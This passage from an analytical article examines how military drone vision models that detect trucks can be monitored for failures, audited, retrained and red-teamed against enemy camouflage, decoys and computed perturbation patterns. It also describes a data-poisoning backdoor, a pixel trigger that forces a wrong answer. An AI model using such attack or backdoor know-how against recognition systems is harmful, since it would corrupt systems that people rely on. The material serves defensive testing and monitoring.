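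The previous section introduced the CuSum procedure for daily alert counts. Hospitals use a version for outcomes that are either good or bad, and Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, give its formula:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + W_t)

Here t counts the cases and W_t is the weight of the latest one. If m₀ is the normal miss rate and m₁ is the rate that would be unacceptable, then

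W = ln(m₁ ÷ m₀) for a missed truck

W = ln((1 − m₁) ÷ (1 − m₀)) for a truck the model found

With m₀ at 10% and m₁ at 22.5%, each miss adds 0.81 to the total and each truck found subtracts 0.15. Rounding the ratio makes the total simple enough to keep on paper. The auditors add 5 points for each miss, subtract 1 for each truck found, and never let the total go below zero. A miss, two finds and another miss take the total from 0 to 5, 4, 3 and then 8. The auditors raise an alarm when it reaches a limit.

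| Limit | Average trucks between false alarms | Average trucks until the alarm after recall falls to 77.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 110 | 20 |
| 22 | 1,000 | 47 |
| 34 | 10,000 | 81 |

Auditors who find ten trucks a day and set the running total's limit at 22 would wait about five days for a true alarm and get a false one roughly every 100 days. If they repeated the 54-truck test instead, they would get a false alarm about every 1,360 trucks and need 67 trucks on average to detect the fall, even if the fall began exactly at the start of a batch. A running total with a limit of 24 does better on both measures, with a false alarm about every 1,500 trucks and detection after about 53. A separate running total for painted trucks, also with a limit of 22, would trigger an alarm after about nine painted trucks.

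The right limit depends on the data. Hubig and colleagues recommend simulating many sequences in which performance is normal, recording the highest total in each, and choosing a limit that only a small share of them, such as 5%, exceed. They also found that a hospital with only about seven relevant patients a year usually got no alarm within the year, even when its results had truly worsened. A military that sees a certain air-defence launcher seven times a year would have the same difficulty.

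*KAISEN* (2026) applied cumulative tests to subgroups of patients and tried three alarm limits in 48 simulated runs. None of the limits detected the change in every run. At the middle limit, one of the three random seeds used in the simulations produced all 27 false alarms, and another produced seven of the eight missed changes. The paper therefore recommends no default limit and advises calibrating the limit on data from the population in use. It also warns that averaging the delay over successful detections leaves out the missed changes, which can make a strict limit look faster than it is.

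Some misses are less surprising than others. Surgeons adjust for this by giving each patient an expected risk, and auditors could do the same for each truck. If p is the expected chance of a miss and R is the increase in the odds that the test should detect (2.6 in this example), the weights become

W = ln(R ÷ (1 − p + Rp)) for a miss

W = ln(1 ÷ (1 − p + Rp)) for a find

When the test adjusts for conditions, a truck missed in fog, where the model usually misses 40%, adds 0.46 to the total, and one missed in clear weather, where it usually misses 5%, adds 0.88. But this adjustment can also hide enemy action. If developers include "striped" among the conditions that make a truck hard to find, missed striped trucks will eventually count as normal. If convoys began to wait for fog, the resulting misses would also count for less.

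A cumulative test of this kind will eventually raise a false alarm, however high the limit. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses testing by betting, which limits the chance of ever raising one. In a simple version, the auditors start with a stake of 1, multiply it by 2.25 for each miss and by 0.86 for each find, and raise an alarm when it reaches 20. If recall stays at 90% or better, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%. If recall is 77.5% from the beginning, the alarm comes after about 45 trucks.

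The drawback is that good results shrink the stake. After 200 trucks at 90% recall, the stake will typically have fallen so low that detecting a later drop in recall takes about 160 extra trucks. The running total avoids this because it can't fall below zero. That property is more useful for a model that has worked well for months and may fail suddenly.

Auditors could also vary how many frames they check, reviewing a few a day while the total is near zero and many more once it starts to climb. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026), a paper on monitoring with limited labels, cites as a close precedent a 2013 procedure by Banerjee and Veeravalli that skips observations while the evidence points to no change.

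### Finding out whether the enemy caused it

When an alarm shows that recall has probably fallen, the best first test of the cause is to measure recall on objects that the enemy doesn't control. Suppose the model also has a class for civilian trucks. If recall falls by 12.5 points on enemy trucks but by only 1 point on civilian trucks on the same road, weather explains little of the fall, since fog or snow should affect both.

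This comparison needs more data than the alarm did because it combines four uncertain recall estimates, one before and one after for each kind of vehicle. With 46 vehicles in each of the four groups, the 11.5-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points, so it could be due to chance. With 200 in each group, the margin falls to about 9 points, and the difference is clear.

Comparing a model's recall on military trucks with its recall on civilian vehicles can mislead analysts about enemy adaptation, even with plenty of data. Military trucks may collect mud on dirt tracks or drive before dawn, when civilians are asleep, and both would lower recall on them without any disguise. Enemy smoke can cause the opposite error. If it drifts over the whole road, both kinds of vehicle become harder to see, and the comparison would wrongly point to natural causes. Enemy trucks without disguise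 paint are a useful second control because they use the same roads at the same hours as the painted trucks.

Another clue is a fall in recall soon after a model update, which could mean that the enemy has responded to the new version. But if developers update the model every four weeks, about one fall in four will begin within a week after an update by chance. A faulty update could also cause the fall. Developers can check for this by running the new version on older labelled images. If it still finds 90% of the trucks in them, the software is probably fine, and the trucks or the conditions have changed.

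The enemy may also be reacting to something other than the update. Ukraine's mid-range attacks quadrupled between February and May 2026, according to Lrytas, and the striped trucks appeared at the end of May. Losses from that many attacks would be reason enough to try painting the trucks, whatever software the drones carried.

The way misses spread can also point to adaptation. Snow affects every unit in an area at once, whereas a disguise often starts at one workshop. If the model misses one brigade's trucks in three places with different weather, the cause is more likely to be the brigade than the weather, though the brigade may just drive a different kind of truck. Drivers also copy each other's ideas quickly, so a disguise that spreads through online photographs could appear along the whole front within days and look like a change of season.

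Captured equipment gives the strongest evidence, because the side using the model can experiment on it. It could film a striped truck, wash off the paint and film it again from the same angle in the same light. If the model misses the painted truck but finds the clean one, the paint is the cause, at least for that truck and that view. Captured decoys allow a similar test. Russia now uses inexpensive inflatable aircraft, tanks and air-defence systems, some of them from China, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026). A team that obtained an inflatable tank could put it beside a real one and run the model on aerial footage of both.

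A photograph alone reaches only the first step of the evidence scale. Captured vehicles can also mislead, because they may not be typical. If a good disguise keeps trucks from being hit, the wrecks the other side captures will tend to be those whose disguise failed.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Independent audits are slow, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate a model's accuracy from its own output. *Suitability Filter* (2025) calls this unsupervised accuracy estimation. In this setting, the developers have labels for images collected before deployment, but none for images from where the model is now used.

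The simplest method tracks the model's average confidence score. On the invented road, that score was 0.78 when precision was 90%. With paint and decoys, the score drops to about 0.765, so a developer who assumed that precision and confidence move together would estimate precision at around 88%. Precision is actually 78.5%, mainly because the decoys score as high as real trucks.

A detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes for one object and keeps the best. In *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025) estimate detection performance from how closely the discarded boxes agree with the kept box and how high the overlapping boxes score. They built and tested the method on images they had corrupted to varying degrees, and its estimates were more accurate than those of earlier methods.

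Corrupted images can reasonably stand in for bad weather or a dirty lens, but a good inflatable tank will produce neat, confident, overlapping boxes, just as a real one does. If the detector never proposes a truck, there are no boxes to measure, and Zlotnikov and colleagues' work on unfamiliar backgrounds suggests that most misses happen this way.

*Learning to Evaluate* (2026) takes a more general approach. It summarises how a model's behaviour on new data differs from its behaviour on its training data, and a second program estimates performance from that summary. The second program must be trained on cases with known right answers. If none of those cases involved an opponent, there is little reason to trust its estimates against one.

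All these methods assume that the link between what the software can observe and whether it is right stays roughly the same. This is often approximately true for natural drift, because blur tends to lower both scores and accuracy, but an enemy who builds decoys is trying to break that link.

Methods that estimate how common each class has become rely on a more explicit assumption. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang and Batista (2026) assume that p(x|y), the distribution of appearances within each class, does not change. Their method updates its estimate after every sample and outperformed the best existing methods of its type on two standard image collections, but camouflage directly violates the assumption by changing how targets within a class look.

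Under the same assumption, that the model always finds 90% of trucks and flags 40 civilian vehicles, we can estimate the number of trucks as (alerts − 40) ÷ 0.9. With paint and decoys there are 395 alerts, so the formula gives 394 trucks. This is close to the true number of 400, even though the model's actual recall is 77.5%, not the assumed 90%.

Tests that compare the images themselves can fail too. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) ran three such tests on several kinds of change, using 1,000 images at a time. For adversarial changes to small everyday photographs, two of the tests detected none and the third detected them in one comparison in 15 (7%). Those changes were designed to leave the pixels almost unchanged. White stripes would be far easier to notice, so the result applies more to subtle changes than to the trucks photographed in Ukraine.

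*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes training a separate "audit model" to signal when a classifier is unreliable, which may work better than retraining the classifier. In one of its examples, which resembles the case of the painted trucks, a feature that made no difference in the old data starts to determine how uncertain the classifier's answer is. An audit model might learn from independently found trucks that white paint is a warning sign. Six painted trucks are enough to raise an alarm, but training an audit model would probably take many more.

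Label-free estimates can still help reviewers decide where to look first. If the estimate drops on one road, they can search more of that road's unflagged frames, but a steady estimate on another road doesn't justify skipping it.

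## Responding, retraining and retesting

Once an audit has shown that a model misses painted trucks, and a comparison with unpainted ones suggests that the paint is the cause, the side using the model can respond in several ways. It can warn its operators and have people review more footage, restrict the model to conditions where it still works, lower the confidence cut-off, add a sensor, or retrain. Retraining takes longest, so the other measures often have to limit the damage in the meantime.

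This example uses the invented road from the last two sections, with paint but no decoys. Each day 400 military trucks use the road. The model finds 270 of the 300 unpainted trucks and 40 of the 100 painted ones. Suppose 3,600 civilian vehicles also pass each day and the model flags 40 of them.

### Warnings and restrictions

A warning can go out within the hour, but checking alerts more carefully won't find the trucks the model missed, so people have to search the unflagged footage. This should work against stripes, since Humphreys told RFE/RL that a human can easily see through the disguise. Reviewing one road's 48,000 unflagged frames from the day at ten seconds each would take 133 hours. If each truck appears in five consecutive frames, reviewers can look at every fifth frame and cut that to 27 hours, a day's work for four people. Covering 50 roads would take about 170 people, so reviewers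 have to concentrate on the roads where the audit found painted trucks.

The warning should specify which error to expect. Paint makes a lack of alerts less trustworthy, while decoys make alerts less trustworthy. A vague message that the model is unreliable could lead operators to reject correct alerts.

Switching the model off would rarely help. On this road it would give up 310 correct detections a day without finding any of the 90 trucks the model misses. The enemy may also want the model switched off. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024), an article on the law of war, describes a strategy in which an opponent tries to cause enough errors, of any kind, that the other side loses faith in its system and withdraws it. A narrower restriction is to keep using the alerts but stop assuming that a road without alerts has no trucks on it.

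Stricter limits make sense when errors endanger people, as when a drone selects its own targets and its model has begun to flag civilian lorries. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), the main US policy on such weapons, requires a weapon to stay within limits of time, area and operating conditions that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off the engagement or get further input from an operator.

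### Lowering the cut-off

The confidence cut-off is a setting that the side using the model can change the same day. Lowering it will recover some painted trucks, but because it applies to every vehicle on the road, the model will also flag more civilian vehicles as military. The size of that increase can be estimated by assuming that the scores of painted trucks, unpainted trucks and civilian vehicles follow three bell curves of equal width. The detection rates at the present cut-off then determine how far apart the curves lie, and the rates at a lower cut-off can be calculated from those distances.

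| Painted trucks found | Unpainted trucks found | Civilian vehicles flagged | Alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 (present cut-off) | 270 of 300 | 40 | 350 | 89% |
| 60 of 100 | 289 of 300 | 135 | 484 | 72% |
| 75 of 100 | 296 of 300 | 314 | 685 | 54% |
| 90 of 100 | 299 of 300 | 814 | 1,203 | 32% |

The number of civilian vehicles flagged for each extra truck rises steeply as the model detects more trucks. Going from 40 painted trucks detected to 60 adds 39 trucks of both kinds and 95 civilian vehicles, or about 2.4 civilian vehicles per truck. Going from 75 to 90 adds 18 trucks and 500 civilian vehicles, or about 28 per truck.

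Human review reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. If an operator wrongly approves one in fifty of the civilian vehicles that the model flags, he approves fewer than one a day at the present cut-off and about 16 a day at the lowest cut-off. These figures assume he is as careful with 1,203 alerts as with 350, which seems unlikely.

De Cubber's example of the military bus and the school bus shows where this becomes unacceptable. Suppose a repainted military bus scores 0.45 and a school bus on the same road scores 0.42. The model flags neither at a cut-off of 0.5 and both at 0.4. De Cubber told RFE/RL that the list of things a military AI may target must stay tightly constrained. One way to follow his advice is to set a separate cut-off for each class, lowering it for trucks but not for buses.

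A lower cut-off is reasonable if a person or a second drone takes a closer look after an alert, but reckless if the next step is a strike.

Lowering the cut-off may also recover fewer trucks than the table suggests. Zlotnikov and colleagues' work on changed backgrounds suggested that detectors often propose no box for an object they miss. If that were true of 30 of the 60 missed painted trucks, the detector could find no more than 70 painted trucks at any cut-off.

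### Adding a sensor

Suppose a thermal camera finds 80% of trucks, painted or not, and its errors are independent of the ordinary camera's. The ordinary camera misses 60% of painted trucks and the thermal camera misses 20% of those, so together they miss 12%, and recall on painted trucks rises from 40% to 88%. If the thermal camera flags another 40 civilian vehicles a day, daily false alerts rise to about 80. Lowering the model's cut-off to reach 88% would mean flagging about 700 civilian vehicles a day.

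Zhang and colleagues also recommend combining sensors, and say it can help to combine images that have different resolutions or were taken at different rates. If a drone already carries both cameras, it may need only new software. Otherwise its maker has to add a second camera and train a model on thermal footage, and the extra weight and price matter a lot on a $6,000 polystyrene aircraft. The enemy may then start to hide heat as well, though hiding a moving truck's heat is much harder than painting the truck.

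### Who is responsible when a countermeasure misdirects a weapon

Suppose the enemy hangs banners with a computed pattern on a block of flats, a drone's model labels the building a military target, and the drone attacks it. On one reading of the law of war, the drone's owner has carried out the attack and has all the duties of an attacker, just as if a deception had made the owner's bomb miss. Kwik objects that the owner may have had no way of noticing the pattern beforehand. If neither side accepts an attacker's duties, civilians lose the protection those duties provide.

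He proposes to decide the matter by what the author of the countermeasure intended or could foresee:

- If he means to turn the weapon against its owner's forces or against civilians, he is carrying out an attack. Directing it at civilians is unlawful in any case.
- If he wants the weapon to waste its munitions and doesn't care on what, he is carrying out an attack when he can reasonably foresee death, injury or damage.
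- If he only wants to hide his own troops, he normally isn't attacking anyone, because the weapon becomes less violent. Kwik notes that a broader reading could count severe interference with an opponent's military capacity as an attack.

An enemy who counts as the attacker must verify what the misdirected weapon will hit, weigh the likely harm to civilians, and reduce it where possible, for instance by using the pattern only when few people are nearby. Even an enemy who doesn't count as the attacker must take constant care to spare civilians.

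This is one scholar's proposal, and Kwik says that no binding rule deals specifically with countermeasures against AI. The Oslo Manual, which a group of legal experts published in 2020, is more lenient on the enemy. It appears to leave an attacker's duties with the weapon's owner if the enemy foresees, but doesn't intend, that his interference will make the weapon indiscriminate. Kwik wants to shift those duties to the enemy because many computed patterns are invisible to the owner until they take effect. That reason hardly applies to a wooden tank or a heap of branches, which are visible and which armies have long used as lawful ruses.

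Under Kwik's scheme, a crew that paints stripes on a truck to hide it is not carrying out an attack, so the drone's owner keeps his usual duties. Some of these would remain even if the enemy were the attacker, including the duty to keep checking that the system is reliable enough to use. Kwik limits that duty to countermeasures the owner can foresee and identify. An audit therefore probably has a legal effect, because an owner who has confirmed that stripes or decoys mislead his model can no longer call the resulting errors unforeseeable.

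Kwik also considers disguises that make software label a soldier as a civilian. Pretending to be a civilian can be perfidy, a forbidden abuse of the law's protection. He leans towards the view that only a person can be deceived in this sense, so fooling only the model would not be perfidy. The case for calling it perfidy is stronger if an operator cancels a strike because of the label, especially if the enemy deliberately chose that label.

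### Collecting and labelling new images

Humphreys thinks developers would need thousands of images of painted vehicles. If 100 painted trucks pass each day and people find every one, collecting 2,000 passes takes 20 days. If the developers save only the 40 passes a day that the model flags, it takes 50 days, and the images would mainly show the painted trucks that are easiest for the model to detect. If the same 100 trucks keep coming back, 2,000 passes show only 100 paint jobs.

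Developers in a hurry may use pictures from the internet. Kwik describes how an opponent can leave doctored data online for careless developers to collect. The data can create a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model err whenever a chosen trigger appears. In one experiment he cites, researchers planted a backdoor in a program that reads handwritten digits, so that it answered "8" whenever a single pixel appeared in the bottom-right corner of the picture. The program would pass any test that didn't contain the pixel. An enemy could also paint a few trucks in a pattern he doesn't plan to use and let drones film them. Using footage from its own sensors protects the fielding side against doctored files, but not against staged scenes like this.

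Labelling 2,000 images takes 67 hours at two minutes an image, including a check by a second person. The labels should record each vehicle's surface and the source of the picture, so that developers can later test painted trucks separately or remove a suspicious batch. Outsourcing the work saves time but lets more people influence the data. Kwik mentions that the Pentagon has used gig workers to label images for a drone project, and warns against letting laypeople decide who is a combatant.

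### Training for more than the last paint scheme

If stripes appear only on military trucks in the new training images, the model can learn that stripes mean "military truck". This rule works at first. Suppose a quarter of the 400 military trucks have stripes but only four of the 3,600 civilian vehicles do. A striped vehicle is military 96% of the time, compared with 10% for all vehicles on the road. But the enemy can wash the paint off, change the pattern, or put stripes on decoys. The model may also flag a civilian van with a bold design on its side as military.

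Synthetic images can weaken this shortcut. Developers use software to add stripes, swirls, spots and patches to labelled pictures of ordinary trucks. They add the same patterns to pictures of civilian lorries, so that the pattern no longer reveals the class and the model has to use shape, wheels or size instead. This sacrifices some accuracy on the stripes now in use in the hope of better accuracy on patterns that appear later, such as swirls. Developers can also start this work before they have thousands of real photographs.

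To find out whether the model has learned more than a list of patterns, developers can create 20 patterns, train on 15 and test on the other five. If the model does well on the 15 but poorly on the five, the next paint job will probably fool it too. Synthetic pictures can't replace a final test on real painted trucks, since an editing program may draw paint that looks nothing like real paint from a drone. With Stein and colleagues' edited pictures of camouflage, their detector regained only 13.1 of the 29.8 points of mAP it had lost (44%).

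### Checking what the new model has forgotten

A retrained model can get worse at recognising vehicles that haven't changed, particularly if the developers train it mostly on the new images. For example, retraining might raise recall on painted trucks from 40% to 90% but lower it on unpainted ones from 90% to 87%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what share of the trucks are painted.

| Painted trucks on the road | Extra painted trucks found | Unpainted trucks lost | Net change |
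|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 400 | 50 | 9 | +41 |
| 20 of 400 | 10 | 11 | −1 |

When paint is rare, a three-point loss on everything else cancels the new model's benefit. The side fielding the model could then run both the old and new models, but this would produce more false alerts.

To measure such a loss, developers should run both versions on the same old images and count the trucks that only one version finds. Suppose the old version finds 900 of 1,000 unpainted trucks and the new one finds 885. If these results came from two separate sets of trucks, the gap of 15 would be only 1.1 standard errors and could easily be chance. But if both versions were tested on the same trucks, and only the old version found 40 of them and only the new one found 25, the gap is 15 ÷ √65, or 1.9 standard errors, which is a good reason to look more closely before release.

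Civilian vehicles need their own test. Because 3,600 pass each day, a rise of one percentage point in the share the model wrongly flags would add 36 false alerts a day to the present 40.

The new version then goes out to the drones. It is safer to give it to a few units first and keep the old version ready, in case the new one fails in a way the tests missed. Operators also have to know which version they are using, because an instruction such as "search this road by eye" may apply to only one version.

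### The race between paint and updates

Zhang and colleagues compare the problem with the radar contest of the Second World War, in which each side had to notice quickly when its equipment had been defeated, withdraw it and issue something better. For AI systems, they estimate that developing a software fix or new tactics takes days to weeks, installing the software takes hours, and training personnel takes weeks. The time needed to notice the problem varies greatly because it depends on luck and how often somebody checks.

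A simple formula shows what these delays cost. Suppose the enemy changes his paint every T days, and the fielding side needs R days from each change to get a working update onto its drones. Recall on the repainted trucks is 0.4 for the first R days and 0.9 for the rest. The mean is

mean recall = 0.9 − 0.5 × min(R/T, 1)

With R = 10 and T = 30, it is 0.73.

| | New paint every 10 days | Every 30 days | Every 90 days |
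|---|---|---|---|
| Update takes 3 days | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Update takes 10 days | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Update takes 30 days | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

When R is at least as long as T, every update arrives after the enemy has replaced the paint pattern it was meant for. Retraining then helps only if some of what the model learns also works on the next pattern.

The formula assumes that each update restores recall completely. If it recovers only a fraction f of the loss, the mean becomes

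mean recall = 0.4 + 0.5f × (1 − min(R/T, 1))

The mean is about 0.55 when f = 0.44, R = 10 and T = 30. The value of f is only a rough guide because it comes from the Dutch test, which measured mAP rather than recall. Speeding up such a weak update has limited value, since even an instant one would raise the mean only to 0.62. Doubling f to 0.88 at the same speed would raise it to 0.69.

Developers may have to choose between a quick partial fix and a slow complete one. Suppose synthetic images allow a 44% recovery after 12 days, while real images allow a full recovery after 34.

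| | New paint every 30 days | New paint every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images only | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Real images only | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Synthetic first, then real | 0.53 | 0.76 |

The quick fix is better against an enemy who repaints every month, and the slow one is better against an enemy who repaints every three months. Doing both is at least as good in either case, if the staff can manage it. A lower cut-off can also help while they wait for a full update. If it keeps recall on painted trucks at 60% until the update arrives on day 10, mean recall for T = 30 rises from 0.73 to 0.80, but the model flags 95 more civilian vehicles on each of those ten days.

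Real values of R and T for Ukraine would make these figures far more useful, but Brave1 has declined to give specifics. T also isn't fixed, because an enemy who repaints when his losses rise will repaint sooner if the updates come sooner. Suppose he repaints 20 days after each update, so T = R + 20. Cutting R from 10 days to 5 then raises mean recall from 0.73 to 0.80, slightly less than the 0.82 it would reach if he kept to a 30-day schedule.

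Old images should stay in the training set. If the enemy rotates among three patterns and the model still recognizes the earlier ones, each pattern protects him for R days only once.

Zhang and colleagues describe a defence against model theft that could also cut R to a few hours. The fielding side splits its training data, trains several independent models, uses one and keeps the others in reserve. If an opponent steals the active model, the side replaces it with one the opponent hasn't seen. Zhang's team concluded that this usually does more harm than good, because each model has less training data and is weaker. It would probably help even less against stripes, since none of the models would have been trained on striped trucks.

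### Testing against an opponent who chooses last

An ordinary test asks how well the model handles a fixed set of pictures. The enemy doesn't have to stick to those pictures. He can watch what the new model does and then choose the disguise that works best against it. If r(f, a) is the recall of model f against disguise a, the figure that matters is the lowest r(f, a) over all the disguises he could realistically use. Here are three invented models:

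| | No disguise | Stripes | Swirls | Nets | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 40% |
| Retrained on stripes | 88% | 88% | 42% | 50% | 42% |
| Retrained on many patterns | 87% | 80% | 75% | 52% | 52% |

A test with only plain and striped trucks would favour the model retrained on stripes, although the enemy could cut that model's recall to 42% by changing the pattern. The model retrained on many patterns does better against an enemy who adapts, but it is now weakest against nets rather than paint, so the next test should include nets.

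A red team's job is to find the lowest figure by playing the enemy and trying to defeat the model. Its results depend on what it knows about the model. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving an attacker progressively less information about a small network that sorted everyday pictures into ten classes with 73% accuracy.

| What the attacker had | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% |
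| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Keeping the software secret reduced the attacks' effect by only ten points. The attacks altered digital images directly, and the researchers warned that results would vary from model to model. Still, the findings give little reason to assume that an enemy who has never seen the software is harmless.

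*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, by van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf at TNO, examines the worst case on military footage, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. The researchers trained a detector on infrared videos of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a pickup truck, at distances from 1,000 to 4,500 metres. They then computed a faint pattern to lay over each frame, changing no pixel by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels. A pattern computed only from footage at 1,500 metres cut the median mAP by more than 95% at the other distances. One computed from just two of the vehicles had the same effect on the other seven. A red team therefore can't assume that an attack developed on a few vehicles will work only on those vehicles.

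However, this attack needs access to the camera or its video stream, which a crew painting trucks does not have. A useful test gives the red team full knowledge of the model but realistic means, for instance $500 and one night per truck, with the windscreen and wheels left clear. The team should then paint real trucks and film them from a drone, because a pattern that works on a computer can lose much of its effect on a real vehicle, as Di and colleagues found with a patterned Peugeot.

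The developers shouldn't see all the test disguises in advance. Testers can withhold some, report only the overall score, and replace any disguise whose details have leaked. Otherwise the developers will gradually fit the model to the test, much as they might fit it to the enemy's most recent paint scheme.

The red team can also mistake a chance result for an effective disguise. Suppose it tries 20 disguises on ten trucks each, and the model has an 80% chance of finding each truck, whatever the disguise. There is about a 49% chance that at least one disguise will seem to cut recall to 50% or less. The team should retest its best disguise on new trucks before anyone relies on the result.

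One round of testing and retraining isn't enough, because each retrained model gives the red team something new to study. The most informative measure in each round is recall against the team's new disguise before the developers retrain. If it rises from 40% to 48% to 61% over three rounds, the model is getting better at recognizing targets under disguises it hasn't seen. If it stays near 40%, retraining is helping only against disguises the model has already seen, and any high score afterward will last only until the enemy changes its disguise.

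### What official rules require

Directive 3000.09, which applies to US weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, calls for testing that gives confidence that they will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A test on clean pictures of the enemy's vehicles would not meet that standard. The wording is softer than before, since the previous version referred to measures to "ensure" such performance, while the 2023 version says they should "provide sufficient confidence" in it (Scharre, 2023).

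After fielding a weapon, the armed services must still test any change to it, which would include a retrained model. They must arrange monitoring to identify when a change in the weapon's design or surroundings calls for more tests. Under the directive, AI should also be able to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing.

How much approval a retrained model needs depends on what it controls. The directive doesn't cover unarmed reconnaissance drones, even if their reports guide strikes by others. A drone that attacks only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous and doesn't need the directive's special review by senior officials. An autonomous weapon generally needs that review before development and again before fielding, with exceptions that include some defensive systems. It must go through both reviews again if the expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those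 covered by the earlier approval. An enemy's switch from paint to mass-produced decoys could meet that test, though a change from painted stripes to swirls might not.

If a review added 20 days to a ten-day update, mean recall against an enemy who repaints every 30 days would fall from 0.73 to 0.40. This creates pressure to approve updates faster. A memo on counter-drone systems, signed by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in September 2026, shows how that might work. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo is meant to speed approval of network connections for tested systems to days or weeks. It also allows interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk, and bars repeat safety reviews unless a material change creates new risk. If a similar rule covered recognition models, it would be hard to decide whether new training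 data count as a material change. For a model that chooses targets they probably should, because retraining can alter how it treats vehicles the update wasn't meant to address.

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the order to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged clearer definitions. It is uncertain whether a new text has replaced the 2023 version.

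Senator Ruben Gallego questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) warned that foreign opponents might manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing an incident, and that the United States could then lose access to bases or airspace abroad. By that reasoning, a rushed update to catch striped trucks could introduce an error more useful to the enemy than the one it fixed.

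Britain's Joint Service Publication 936 calls for "appropriate human oversight" of military AI, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website. To oversee a model that misses painted trucks, people would have to check the footage it didn't flag as well as its alerts.
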